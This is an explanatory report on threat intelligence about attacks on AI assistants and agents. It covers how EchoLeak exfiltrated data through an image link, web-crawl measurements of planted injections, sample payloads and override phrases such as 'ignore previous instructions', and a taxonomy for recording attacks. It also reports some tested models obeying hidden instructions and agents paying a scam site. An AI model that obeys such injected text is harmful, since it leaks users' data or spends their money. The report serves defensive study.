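# Threat intelligence on attacks against AI models and agents: prompt injection, jailbreak families and supply-chain advisories

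## What is threat intelligence, and what changes when the target is an AI agent?

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they use, collected and analysed to help defenders decide what to do. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a literature review from the telecoms company Orange, describes it as a process of collecting, analysing and sharing information about threats so that organisations can anticipate, detect and respond to attacks. The process is a cycle, because defenders use what they see while responding to attacks in the next round of collection.

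A case from ordinary computer security shows the steps. The American security company Mandiant had tracked an espionage group for years (collection) and concluded that its operations since 2006 pointed to one unit of the Chinese army (analysis). In February 2013 it published a report on the group, which it named APT1, and *Mandiant Exposes APT1* (Mcwhorter, 2013) announced the release of 3,000 indicators with the report (distribution). Others then acted on the material. A developer of the network monitor Bro wrote a module that searched traffic for APT1's domain names, and the Emerging Threats project published detection signatures for many of the group's tools.

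An *indicator of compromise*, or indicator, is a concrete trace that a defender can check for, such as a malicious file's hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. A *technique* is a way of attacking that isn't tied to any particular text or file. Phishing, for example, is the technique of sending deceptive mail to get a foothold, whatever the mail looks like. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, such as a bug in a PDF library that allows code hidden in a PDF to run. Many vulnerabilities have a public identifier called a CVE number. An *advisory* is the notice in which the library's maker names the flaw, the affected versions and the remedy. A security team searches its machines for the hash, watches its mail for phishing, and uses the advisory to find out whether it has an affected version of the library and what to install instead.

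### An assistant that reads the mail

An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can cause actions. For example, an agent might read a company's email and send replies. For each task, the software around the model combines the company's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails to handle into a single text, called the prompt. The model continues that text, and if the continuation contains a command to send a reply, the software sends it.

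In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters the malicious instructions into the assistant themselves. For example, an employee might type a command into the chat window that overrides the company's instructions and gets the assistant to forward the finance director's correspondence. In indirect prompt injection, an outsider with no access to the assistant puts the same command in an email, perhaps in white text on a white background, and waits for the assistant to read it. The victim is the person whose mailbox the assistant is serving. A jailbreak gets the assistant to produce something the model's developer trained it to refuse, and it can succeed without leaking anyone's mail. For example, a user might obtain working malware by presenting the request as role-play.

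The company can also let the attacker in much earlier. It might train the model further on a downloaded set of sample emails, where someone may have planted examples in which an email containing a rare phrase gets a reply with confidential files attached. The trained assistant then behaves normally until an email with that phrase arrives. Such a dataset is called poisoned, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The company might also add a calendar tool from a public directory that books meetings but also sends a copy of every message it handles to the tool's author.

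EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant, comes close to the indirect case. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) describes how it worked. One long email repeated the attacker's instructions under many topic headings, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. The instructions led Copilot to include an image link whose address carried data from the user's context. Copilot normally removed such links but missed this one because of its format. A Microsoft preview service, trusted under the company's own rules, then passed the request to the attacker.

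### Why jailbreaks and injections need separate names

Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in the best-known ranking of security risks in language-model applications, says it is one in which the input makes the model disregard its safety protocols entirely. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them different techniques, though it notes that people often use the words as synonyms.

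The distinction between prompt injection and jailbreaks is worth keeping in threat intelligence because the two have different remedies. According to OWASP's entry, application developers can reduce prompt injection through the instructions they give the model and the way they handle input, but preventing jailbreaks requires continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms. Reports of prompt injection therefore need to reach whoever built the application and gave it permissions, while reports of jailbreaks need to reach the model's developer. McHugh draws a similar line between "alignment bypass", which defeats a model's trained refusals, and "capability abuse", which steers an agent into using permissions it already holds. EchoLeak was mainly capability abuse, since Copilot had legitimate access to the data. An organisation that had filed the attack under "jailbreak" would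 have looked for the remedy in the wrong place. Some attacks do both, and McHugh's scheme for recording them allows for that.

### Endless rewording and the pyramid of pain

Mandiant's report also prompted the best-known account of why some indicators are worth more than others, David Bianco's *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). Bianco complained that almost nobody was using the APT1 indicators effectively. People discussed the long list of domain names but largely ignored an appendix describing traces of more than 40 of the group's tools. His pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble it causes an attacker when a defender detects them and responds quickly enough to make them useless to the attacker. The first two columns below follow his account, and the third applies it, as an illustration, to an attack on the mail assistant.

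| Level, from the base up | What the attacker must do to replace it | Counterpart in an attack on the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Change a single bit of the file | The exact text of the malicious mail |
| IP address | Switch to another, or use a proxy service | The server that sent the mail |
| Domain name | Register and host a new one, then wait up to a day or two | The site that receives the stolen text |
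| Network and host artefacts | Work out what gave the tool away and reconfigure it | A peculiar way of hiding text or formatting links |
| Tools | Find or write a replacement and learn to use it | A program that generates and tests injections |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Learn a new way of working | Getting the assistant to obey a stranger and send data out |

An attacker can reword injected text endlessly and keep its effect, so a hash of the email that carried it is soon useless. Malware hashes have the same weakness, since flipping one unused bit produces a hash that, as Bianco notes, bears no relation to the old one. The larger difference seems to be in what variants have in common. Variants of a malicious program usually share code, which lets defenders recognise them with signatures or with "fuzzy" hashes that stay similar when a file changes a little. Two injections with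 the same effect need not share a word, or even a language. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns against filters that block known bad phrases because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

That pushes defenders towards the top of the pyramid, to techniques and goals. McHugh separates three things that a copied-out prompt runs together: the intent, the wording, and what the product does once the model has interpreted the wording. Requests to show the current customer's details, pull the active account record or dump the customer's row all have the same intent. He proposes that analysts label an attack by the tool it targets, the place where its output does damage and the effect it seeks, and exchange the records in existing formats such as STIX, a machine-readable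 standard for threat intelligence. For the mail assistant, a rule at this level might raise an alarm whenever the assistant tries to send internal material to an address outside the company right after reading a stranger's message, however that message is worded.

Detecting techniques is also more work for the defender. *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from Sqrrl, a security company where Bianco worked, points out that hashes and IP addresses are easy to obtain and load into security tools, while techniques are harder to identify and apply. The alarm just described would also go off when an employee legitimately wants to send a document to a new customer. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes a method for building detections on Bianco's principle that higher levels of detection make the attacker's work harder, and it calls for these detections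 to be accurate as well as robust.

The lower levels are still useful when the attack comes as a file. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce the hashes of four malicious files found in two model repositories on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, along with an associated IP address. Checking a downloaded model against such a list takes almost no effort, and a match is nearly certain to be right, but the company learns very little if there is no match. For detecting altered copies, the review suggests similarity hashing, including methods that would compress a model's weights or architecture into a fingerprint that changes only slightly when the model does.

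### Why there may never be a patch

Security professionals often learn about prompt injection by comparing it to an older attack, SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and a careless application runs them. In both attacks, the system treats data as instructions. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a proper fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently. With a parameterised query, the developer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's text separately, so the engine can never interpret that text as a command.

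A language model does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. Developers can try to impose this distinction by marking the CV as data, training the model to prioritise its real instructions, or detecting the hidden line.

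He prefers to call the problem an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused-deputy flaw, an attacker with few privileges gets a more privileged component to make a request on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix that flaw, but he thinks a language model will remain confusable, so they can only make attacks less likely and limit what they can achieve. He recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain its actions. He also approvingly quotes a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's information, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading an email from a stranger would then temporarily lose any tool the company would not give that stranger. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

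This argument is about how current models work, and David C hedges it by saying it is "very possible" that no full mitigation will ever come. It doesn't prove that a differently built model could not separate instructions from data. But it limits what an advisory can offer for the systems that companies run today. The maker of a flawed PDF library can name a version that removes the flaw, while the maker of a mail assistant can block one route, such as a particular form of image link, but the assistant remains open to emails that use another.

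Models also commonly choose each token with some randomness, so the same malicious email may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working. An analyst who tries it ten times has about a 60% chance of seeing no success and may wrongly conclude that it is harmless, while an attacker who sends it to a hundred mailboxes has a more than 99% chance of at least one success. A useful report therefore gives a success rate and the test conditions, rather than only a yes or no under "affected". The uncertainty can also help defenders, because David C expects that attackers will have to refine their attempts, and he suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of this.

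Analysts also may not know exactly which version of a model they tested. A company that installs a software library has a file with a version number, but a company that rents a model over the network does not. The provider may retrain the model, adjust its filters or put a newer model behind the same name without telling anyone. An injection that failed in March may work in April, or the reverse, even though the company has changed nothing.

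### What Krawczyk and colleagues add, and where the record is thin

Krawczyk and colleagues say that classical threat intelligence concentrates on networks, servers and software, and on weaknesses such as buffer overflows and SQL injection. Intelligence for AI, they say, must also cover training data, model weights and architectures, programming interfaces and the infrastructure that runs the model. The weaknesses to track include poisoned data, backdoors, inputs crafted to mislead a model, the recovery of training data from a model's outputs, and prompt injection. The stages of an attack also change. For example, an intruder who wants lasting access may leave a malicious program on a server in an ordinary network, but can use a backdoor inside the model when the target is an AI system. Krawczyk and colleagues take these stages from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques used against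 AI systems.

This is a useful inventory of what to protect, but it includes less about agents. One of the review's own questions is how the two kinds of intelligence differ, and its answer leaves out randomness and silent model updates. Its concrete indicators are mostly file hashes, repository names and IP addresses, all near the base of Bianco's pyramid. It leaves the design and testing of new, AI-specific indicators to future work.

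The sources it surveyed were limited. The AI Vulnerability Database listed only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. The AI Incident Database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026, but it collects harms of every kind, including a pedestrian killed by an autonomous car, and many of them involve no attacker. One collection of prompt injections held 602,000 unlabeled samples.

Incident counts can mislead when records are thin, even if the counting is careful. OWASP (2026) announced that the new edition of its ranking drew on thousands of real incidents. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a testing-software vendor's page, says that incident records made up a quarter of the weight and a practitioner vote the rest. Prompt injection came first again, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten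 on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to stop injection, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may well be right, but the count would also be low if victims failed to notice the attacks or kept quiet about them, or if attackers seldom tried.

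## How common are prompt injections on the live web?

Incident databases only record attacks that somebody notices and reports. Researchers can also search for the injected text itself, without waiting for a victim. The public web is the easiest place to do this, because the free archive Common Crawl publishes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages each.

### From a crawl to a confirmed injection

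Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe such a search in the most detail in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They downloaded about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, which gave them 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as a company's shop or its blog). They collected phrases typical of injections, such as "ignore previous instructions", from earlier research and industry reports, then swapped in synonyms to expand the list to 3,963 phrases. Their software looked for all the phrases in a single pass through each page, but the collection still took 50 parallel processes about four weeks.

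The search produced 27,860 matches, of which the team checked and accepted 12,075 (43%) as injections. The rest came from sources such as tutorials, documentation, code examples and news articles about prompt injection. The share was lower by host, with injections on 285 of the 999 hosts that had a match (29%).

In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, explains that this happens because defenders search for the same phrases they use to explain the attack to each other. The words are identical in a hidden command and in a blog post that quotes one, so an analyst has to look at the context, such as whether somebody concealed the text and whether it gives a model an order or cites one as an example.

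A language model can do part of this work. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google researchers also searched Common Crawl for popular phrases. They then had Google's Gemini model judge the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it belonged to the page's narrative or looked out of place. People reviewed the results. Khodayari and colleagues considered machine-learning detectors but found them too expensive for more than a billion pages. They also warn that an injection may manipulate a language model used as a detector.

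The team grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position in the page, so a reviewer could judge a whole group at once. Two reviewers split the material and cross-checked a random 200 entries from each share. They asked whether the text works as an instruction to a model or only describes or quotes one. The team didn't review matches in HTTP headers this way. These headers are lines of technical information that a server sends ahead of the page, and browsers don't display them. The team counted every header match as real because such phrases serve no purpose in ordinary web traffic. That seems sensible, but about half of the study's "validated" injections depend on this rule.

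### Mostly site owners against scrapers

The team added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet addresses directly and so find servers that no page links to. This brought the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. The reviewers labelled each injection by its apparent aim. The table shows the main aims, and the rows overlap because an injection can have several.

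| Apparent aim | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the model produce nonsense | 8,469 | 6,987 | 1,840 |
| Forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 3,358 | 1,795 |
| Get automated visitors to reveal themselves | 3,096 | 2,356 | 245 |
| Replace the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 1,460 | 121 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 | 1,257 | 139 |
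| Run a harmful command | 157 | 141 | 24 |
| Obtain secrets or the system's instructions | 13 | 10 | 10 |

In the Common Crawl part, site owners placed 81% of the injections, people posting on someone else's platform (for example, in job advertisements) placed 18%, and commenters placed 2%. So the typical injection is a site owner's attempt to annoy or stop scrapers, programs that copy pages to train or feed language models. Some job advertisements include instructions for any AI writing an application to open with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it. Khodayari and colleagues class making a model output nonsense as an "offensive" aim, though a blogger who does this to an uninvited scraper might consider it self-defence.

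Many of the texts differ by only a few words. The team sorted them into 363 templates, and 54 of these account for 95% of all injections. The most common one, which asks for random numbers, appears on 373 hosts. Four of the ten most common templates each occur on a single host, where one operator can put the text on hundreds of pages. Another template, which asks the model to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all those in the collection. Its counts almost exactly match those for a header named X-LLM (1,022 injections on 1,017 hosts), so a single operator or piece of software is probably responsible for nearly all of these injections. The number of people who independently decided to plant an injection must therefore be far smaller than 15,387.

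About 70% of the injections are in parts of the page that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata. Site owners hid many of the others, for example with white text on a white background, so about 87% are hidden in total. The team could confirm only 236 as visible to a human reader.

To see how long injections last, Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of the pages already had an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier. These figures miss injections removed before October 2025, because the team only looked up pages that still had one then. When the team visited the live pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections found in ordinary page text had disappeared, which suggests faster turnover, at least for that type. Some had been in job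 listings that expired or forms that changed, but a few may only have seemed to disappear because the site showed the automated browser a different page.

### How models responded to the collected injections

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work. They randomly selected 100 distinct injections and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's raw response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. People checked the answers from all 5,200 runs.

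The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when the three smallest models received plain text. Across all models, it was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for raw responses. The team's explanation is that plain text removes the clues that somebody hid the passage, so it reads like ordinary content. The rates for HTML and raw responses are low partly because a fifth to a quarter of those runs failed, as the input was too long for some of the models. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction but still obeyed it.

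These figures describe injections found on the web, many of which are jokes or blunt orders not tuned to a particular model. A skilled attacker would presumably do better. The models also had no tools, so the tests measure whether an injection can corrupt a summary, not whether it can steal a file or trigger a payment. Only two of the 13 models were closed commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance.

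### How often would an agent load one?

The study found injections on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion addresses in the crawl, or about one in 124,000. Its headline total of 11,700 pages suggests a higher rate, about one in 100,000, but includes pages from Censys and Shodan that weren't part of the 1.2 billion. An agent that read 10,000 pages a day, picked at random from the crawl, would load an injected page about every 12 days. A provider whose agents read a billion pages a day would load about 8,000 injected pages daily.

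Most of these would not harm the user. Only about 150 pages in the collection contain a harmful command or a request for secrets. Even if all of them had come from Common Crawl, the agent reading 10,000 pages a day would load one roughly every two years. More than half of the injected pages also carry the text in their headers, which a model never receives if its software passes on only the text of the page.

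Real agents follow search results, links and their users' tasks rather than reading pages at random, which can raise or lower the rate at which they encounter injections. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular domains and a sharp increase beyond the 100,000th. Job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even among some of the more popular domains, while banking and air travel sites had low rates. An agent that books flights should therefore load fewer injections than one that screens job advertisements. Attackers can also target agents by getting a page to the top of the results for a particular search or by mailing the text to a particular company. The estimate of one page every 12 days describes the background level of recognisable injections and is of very little use for judging the risk to an organisation that somebody has singled out.

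### Weaponised, or mostly pranks?

Google's researchers found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep agents away, and malicious injections. The malicious ones included a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete the files on a user's machine, which Google considers unlikely to succeed. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that security researchers published in 2025. Most injection authors seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing jokes.

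Google saw malicious cases rise by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no counts, so the increase could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The contents of Common Crawl also change from month to month, so two snapshots are weak evidence of a trend.

Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reached a more alarming conclusion in March 2026, that injection through web pages is being "actively weaponized". It lists 22 techniques for building and hiding the injected text. Its best evidence is a scam page selling "military" glasses, which contained 24 attempts to make an AI system that reviews advertisements approve the scam. The page used transparent and off-screen text, invisible characters inside words, and several languages. A script also inserted one instruction after a delay, to get past scanners that inspect the page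 as it first arrives. This is much more elaborate than anything Google describes, but Unit 42 says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an advertisement checker in actual use.

Unit 42's other cases are more mixed. One is a personal blog with a hidden request to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which Khodayari and colleagues also give as an example. Unit 42 has little information about which attacks succeed, so it rates severity by the action requested. A single hidden instruction for an AI to delete its database therefore counts as "critical", however unlikely it is to work. In the data Unit 42's security products and scanners collect, the most common aim was irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction, at 14.2%. The most common delivery method was visible text, at 37.8%, while Khodayari and colleagues found hardly any injections in visible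 text. The two samples clearly differ, but it is hard to work out why because Unit 42 doesn't report how many pages its percentages are based on.

Sewani's ten examples, from April 2026, are similarly ambiguous. One is a hidden comment instructing agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, and another is an attempt to redirect payments to a donation link. Others are requests for a poem about corn or for the word "cows" over and over. One comment in a page's code has a label that includes the words "AI funnies". Sewani takes this for camouflage in case somebody reviews the code, but it could just as well be an honest description. Another payload contains a request for an API key, a password that programs use, but also an instruction not to reveal "the flag". The hidden answer in a hacking contest is usually called the flag, so the page may be a puzzle.

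Sewani argues that shared templates on several domains suggest "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Copying would explain them equally well, since site owners who copy a joke from one another would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found far more reuse and say their data show no coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, which compares the Google and Forcepoint findings, notes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

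"Weaponized" is a fair description in the sense that some people now plant injections to make money, but it is misleading if readers take it to mean that these attacks regularly work. Google and Khodayari and colleagues are better sources on how common serious attempts are, because they explain where and how they looked. Commercial interests may also affect what each report emphasizes. Palo Alto Networks and Forcepoint sell products that block pages containing injections, and they advertise those products in their reports. Google builds the kind of AI system that these pages target, so it may have a reason to play down the threat. Khodayari and colleagues are academic and independent researchers who are not selling a product in their paper.

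### Attempts, test results and losses

A clearer case of attempted fraud had appeared by early July 2026. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site with documentation for a fake Python package. The attacker filled the page with keywords so that it would top the search results for that package. Hidden text and structured data of the kind search engines read contained instructions for agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key. The page also listed cryptocurrency as a payment option and showed the same options to human developers. Zscaler, another security company that sells detection, traced the site to a GitHub account with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. According to the trade publication SC Media, other sites in the group carried requests for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. One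 of the ten, a fake shop for running shoes, was already among Unit 42's cases, and the $5,000 PayPal comment appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's, so adding up the vendors' reports would count some sites twice.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, then tested it with 26 models in a sealed environment without real money. Four models made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included text instructing models to treat it as the official address. No model accepted the fake site when the real one was also provided. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it was provided with other sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

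Zscaler says these tests demonstrate "measurable real-world impact". They show that a real page can manipulate some models in a laboratory, but nobody lost money in them. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, which is the closest any of the five studies comes to finding a victim, but the amounts were larger than the page requested. Zscaler suggests that the payments may have come from earlier attacks.

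Secondary sources sometimes report attempted attacks as successful ones. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes Zscaler's findings as unauthorised payments that caused financial losses, although nobody has demonstrated such losses. A Forcepoint marketing page calls Sewani's ten payloads "working attacks", although Sewani's post doesn't show that any of them ever worked.

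### What a web crawl cannot see

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that refuse crawlers, which excludes most social media. Google has left those for a separate study. The archive contains no private mail or internal documents, and it does not replace a systematic search of code repositories. A site can also show the injection only to AI agents and give everyone else, including the crawler, a harmless page. Even on the pages the archive covers, a search for known English phrases misses new wording, other languages and text inside images. Khodayari and colleagues therefore call their count a lower bound.

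Mail is probably the most important gap, since EchoLeak worked through an email. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (August 2026) reports a laboratory test at Forcepoint with an injection hidden in a message's HTML. The injection worked every time, but the summariser had no protection. The test shows that mail is a workable route but doesn't measure how often attackers use it.

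Product telemetry covers some of what a crawl misses. A company that filters its customers' mail or web traffic can examine messages and pages as they arrive, including those behind a login. But its customers aren't a random sample of possible victims, and outsiders usually can't check the data.

Another method is to set up decoy systems, or honeypots. A security team might give an agent its own mailbox, put fake passwords in it, publish the address and record every message that tries to get the passwords out. False alarms should be rare, because nobody has a legitimate reason to send such a message. But a decoy only attracts attackers who find it, so it would catch an injection sent to thousands of addresses but miss one written for a particular company's finance department. Some site owners already use injections as decoys to catch agents. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 of these on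 41 pages, including some that try to get an agent to contact an address that no human visitor would use.

Researchers have to search code repositories separately, either by looking for suspicious text or by following links from a known malicious site, as Zscaler did. None of these methods shows what happened after an agent read the text, unless the operator also recorded the agent's actions. Confirmation of successful attacks will mostly have to come from companies that run agents, because their logs can contain both the injected text and the payment or message that followed.

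## How is an attack described so that others can recognise it?

A company whose logs contain both an injection and the payment that followed still has to describe the attack to others. McHugh observes that exploit developers describe a buffer overflow, a classic software attack, as a set of named parts, but describe a prompt injection by quoting its text. A quotation gives analysts no basis for deciding whether two attacks are of the same kind. His examples are white text hidden in a CV and the "DAN" (Do Anything Now) prompt, which asks a chatbot to play a character without rules.

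Several schemes provide shared vocabularies for different aspects of an attack. McHugh's describes the parts of a single prompt injection, MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' methods, and incident databases record the resulting harm.

### The parts of an injection

Suppose a stranger emails the mail assistant a price list with a hidden instruction to forward recent contracts. In McHugh's model, the price list is the *carrier*, the part that would pass as ordinary content without the attack. It has to look normal to a person and be relevant enough for the assistant to retrieve it. The *delivery vector* is how the text reaches the model. Here it is indirect, and the analyst also records email as the channel. *Concealment* covers anything that hides or disguises the instruction, such as white text to get it past people or encoded text to get it past filters. The *context-break* is the passage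 that ends the assistant's legitimate task, so that the model takes what follows as a new instruction. "Ignore all previous instructions" is the familiar version, and a forged system message has the same function.

The *payload* is the instruction to forward the contracts, and the *return channel* is the route by which they reach the attacker, here an outgoing email. An attack that only deletes files needs no return channel. The remaining component, *privilege escalation*, is a change in what the model will or can do. McHugh separates alignment bypass from capability abuse because the literature uses one phrase for both. Forwarding the contracts is capability abuse, since the assistant already has access to the mail. An attack can involve either, both or neither. A separate field records persistence, since an instruction planted in an agent's memory or configuration file can take effect long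 after it arrived.

Most attacks lack some of these parts. McHugh expects a direct jailbreak to need only a payload and an alignment bypass. An indirect attack on an agent usually needs a delivery vector, a carrier, a payload and a return channel, but the context-break is optional. Many of the phrases Khodayari and colleagues used to search the web for injected text are context-breaks, so their searches would tend to miss an injection that adds a plausible instruction to the page without one.

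The payload's label describes the attacker's intent, and a separate field holds the wording. Multiple goals are recorded in order, for example listing the agent's tools and then reading files. These rules clearly distinguish the two attacks in McHugh's example. The DAN prompt arrives directly and is meant to defeat refusals. The CV arrives indirectly and is meant to get the applicant the result they want while the screening system does its normal job of scoring candidates.

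### EchoLeak as a record

McHugh fills in the model for EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a Copilot flaw that let a stranger's email leak data through an image link. He leaves the details of converting such records to STIX for future work.

STIX represents threat intelligence as linked objects. An *attack pattern* object describes a technique, a *vulnerability* object identifies a flaw, and an *indicator* object holds a pattern that software can search for. A companion protocol, TAXII, carries the objects between organisations. The first two columns below follow McHugh's account, and the third illustrates where each field might go in STIX. "Extension" means that STIX has no standard property for the field, so someone would have to define one.

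| Field | EchoLeak | Possible place in STIX |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery vector and channel | Indirect, through an email that Copilot retrieves | Attack pattern, with a reference to the matching ATLAS technique |
| Persistence | The email stays in the mailbox | Extension |
| Carrier | One long email with the instructions repeated under many headings | Email message object |
| Concealment | No separate entry | Extension |
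| Context-break | Structural separators in the email | Extension |
| Privilege escalation | Capability abuse | Extension |
| Payload | Extract secrets from the data Copilot is handling | Extension |
| Return channel | An image link in an unusual format, fetched through a Microsoft Teams preview service | Indicator that matches links of this form |
| Product flaw | CVE-2025-32711 | Vulnerability |

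The analyst would then link the indicator to the attack pattern, and the attack pattern to the vulnerability it targets. Five of the nine fields depend on an extension. Without one, an analyst can put them in a free-text description, but software can't reliably compare such descriptions. A recipient whose software doesn't support the extension may see only the standard objects. Until vendors agree on an extension, an exchange of EchoLeak records would include the CVE number and the link pattern but could easily lose the labels that McHugh considers most useful.

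Those labels could help readers match EchoLeak to older cases. The ATLAS data file (MITRE, 2026) includes a November 2023 demonstration by the security blog Embrace the Red against Bard, Google's assistant at the time. Instructions in a shared Google Doc got Bard to include an image link that carried the user's conversation. Google's rules let the request through because the receiving script was on a Google-owned domain. The carrier and product differ from those in EchoLeak, but the delivery vector, goal and return channel are much the same, and both attacks sent the data through a domain the vendor trusts.

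The same file has an exercise from August 2024 in which researchers from Zenity, an agent security company, emailed false bank details to a Copilot user. They wrote the email so that Copilot would retrieve it when the user looked up where to send a payment. Together, the two cases used EchoLeak's methods for getting instructions into Copilot and data out of it, at least ten months before EchoLeak was disclosed in June 2025. A defender who had recorded both cases by component would have had good reason to check which trusted services a stranger's email could get Copilot to contact.

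MITRE's entry for the Zenity exercise also colour-codes parts of the injected text by the technique each part serves. This comes close to McHugh's decomposition, although he says no existing framework provides one. He adds a fixed set of fields that analysts can compare across cases.

### Would two analysts choose the same labels?

McHugh reports no test of whether independent analysts assign the same labels, although he starts from the problem that analysts disagree on them. He applied the model himself to four examples: an attack that plants instructions in an assistant's memory, a malware sample containing text addressed to AI analysts, a research method for generating jailbreaks, and EchoLeak.

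Analysts might label EchoLeak differently. The format of its image link got it past Copilot's link filter. Under McHugh's rules, text that someone has transformed so that a filter is less likely to notice it counts as concealment, but he records the format under the return channel. His rules allow one fragment to have several labels, so an analyst could correctly record it under both, but that record would not match his. McHugh also expects analysts to disagree about where one goal ends and the next begins.

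His definition of a match also varies. In his advice on threat intelligence, two attacks have the same shape if they share the delivery vector, context-break, type of privilege escalation, ordered goals and return channel. When he restates this in his findings, he leaves out the delivery vector. An employee typing into the chat window and a stranger sending an email could then be using the same technique, which the first definition rules out. A company would want to tell these attacks apart, because it can discipline an employee but has to filter mail from strangers.

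Testing agreement would take fairly little work. Several analysts would label the same attacks independently, and the researchers would correct the result for agreement by chance, because raw agreement can make labels look much more reliable than they are. Suppose two analysts each label 80 of 100 attacks as capability abuse and the other 20 as alignment bypass. Even if they assigned those labels at random, they would agree on about 68 attacks (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84, a common measure called Cohen's kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

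McHugh's closest evidence for his seven fields comes from a taxonomy made only for jailbreaks. When researchers included that taxonomy in the prompt, GPT-5's rate of detecting jailbreaks rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. He concedes that this result does not validate his fields. He recommends recording a range of expected success rates, but his table of cases has no column for it.

### MITRE ATLAS and the evidence behind a technique

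MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, the most widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems. A *tactic* is a goal the attacker has at some stage of an attack, such as getting a first foothold. ATLAS groups techniques under the tactics they serve, and a *case study* lists the techniques somebody used in a particular attack, in order.

ATLAS shares 14 of its 16 tactics with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. The other two are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the training company CyberDefenders, illustrates them with a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's own attack team queried an internal model that allocated cloud resources until they could build a working copy (access). They then used the copy to find inputs it mishandled (staging) and sent these to the real model, which approved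 resources it should have refused. The division between the catalogues is changing, since MITRE's *Updates* (2026) announces that ATT&CK itself will add AI-focused techniques in October 2026.

A record that labels an attack "privilege escalation" is ambiguous unless it also names the classification scheme, because schemes can use the term differently. In ATLAS, it means gaining higher-level permissions. McHugh also uses it for EchoLeak's capability abuse, in which Copilot only used access it already had.

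Published counts of ATLAS's contents differ mainly because the catalogue grows and because some counts include sub-techniques, which are more specific variants of techniques. For version 5.0.0, released in September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. A copy of the May 2026 data file from MITRE (2026) has 16 tactics and 101 techniques. CyberDefenders counts about 170 techniques and sub-techniques in that release, along with 57 case studies. The training organisation EC-Council reports 170 techniques without mentioning sub-techniques, which makes the catalogue look far larger than it does in MITRE's own count. MITRE now publishes monthly releases, so a count is hard to interpret unless its release is given.

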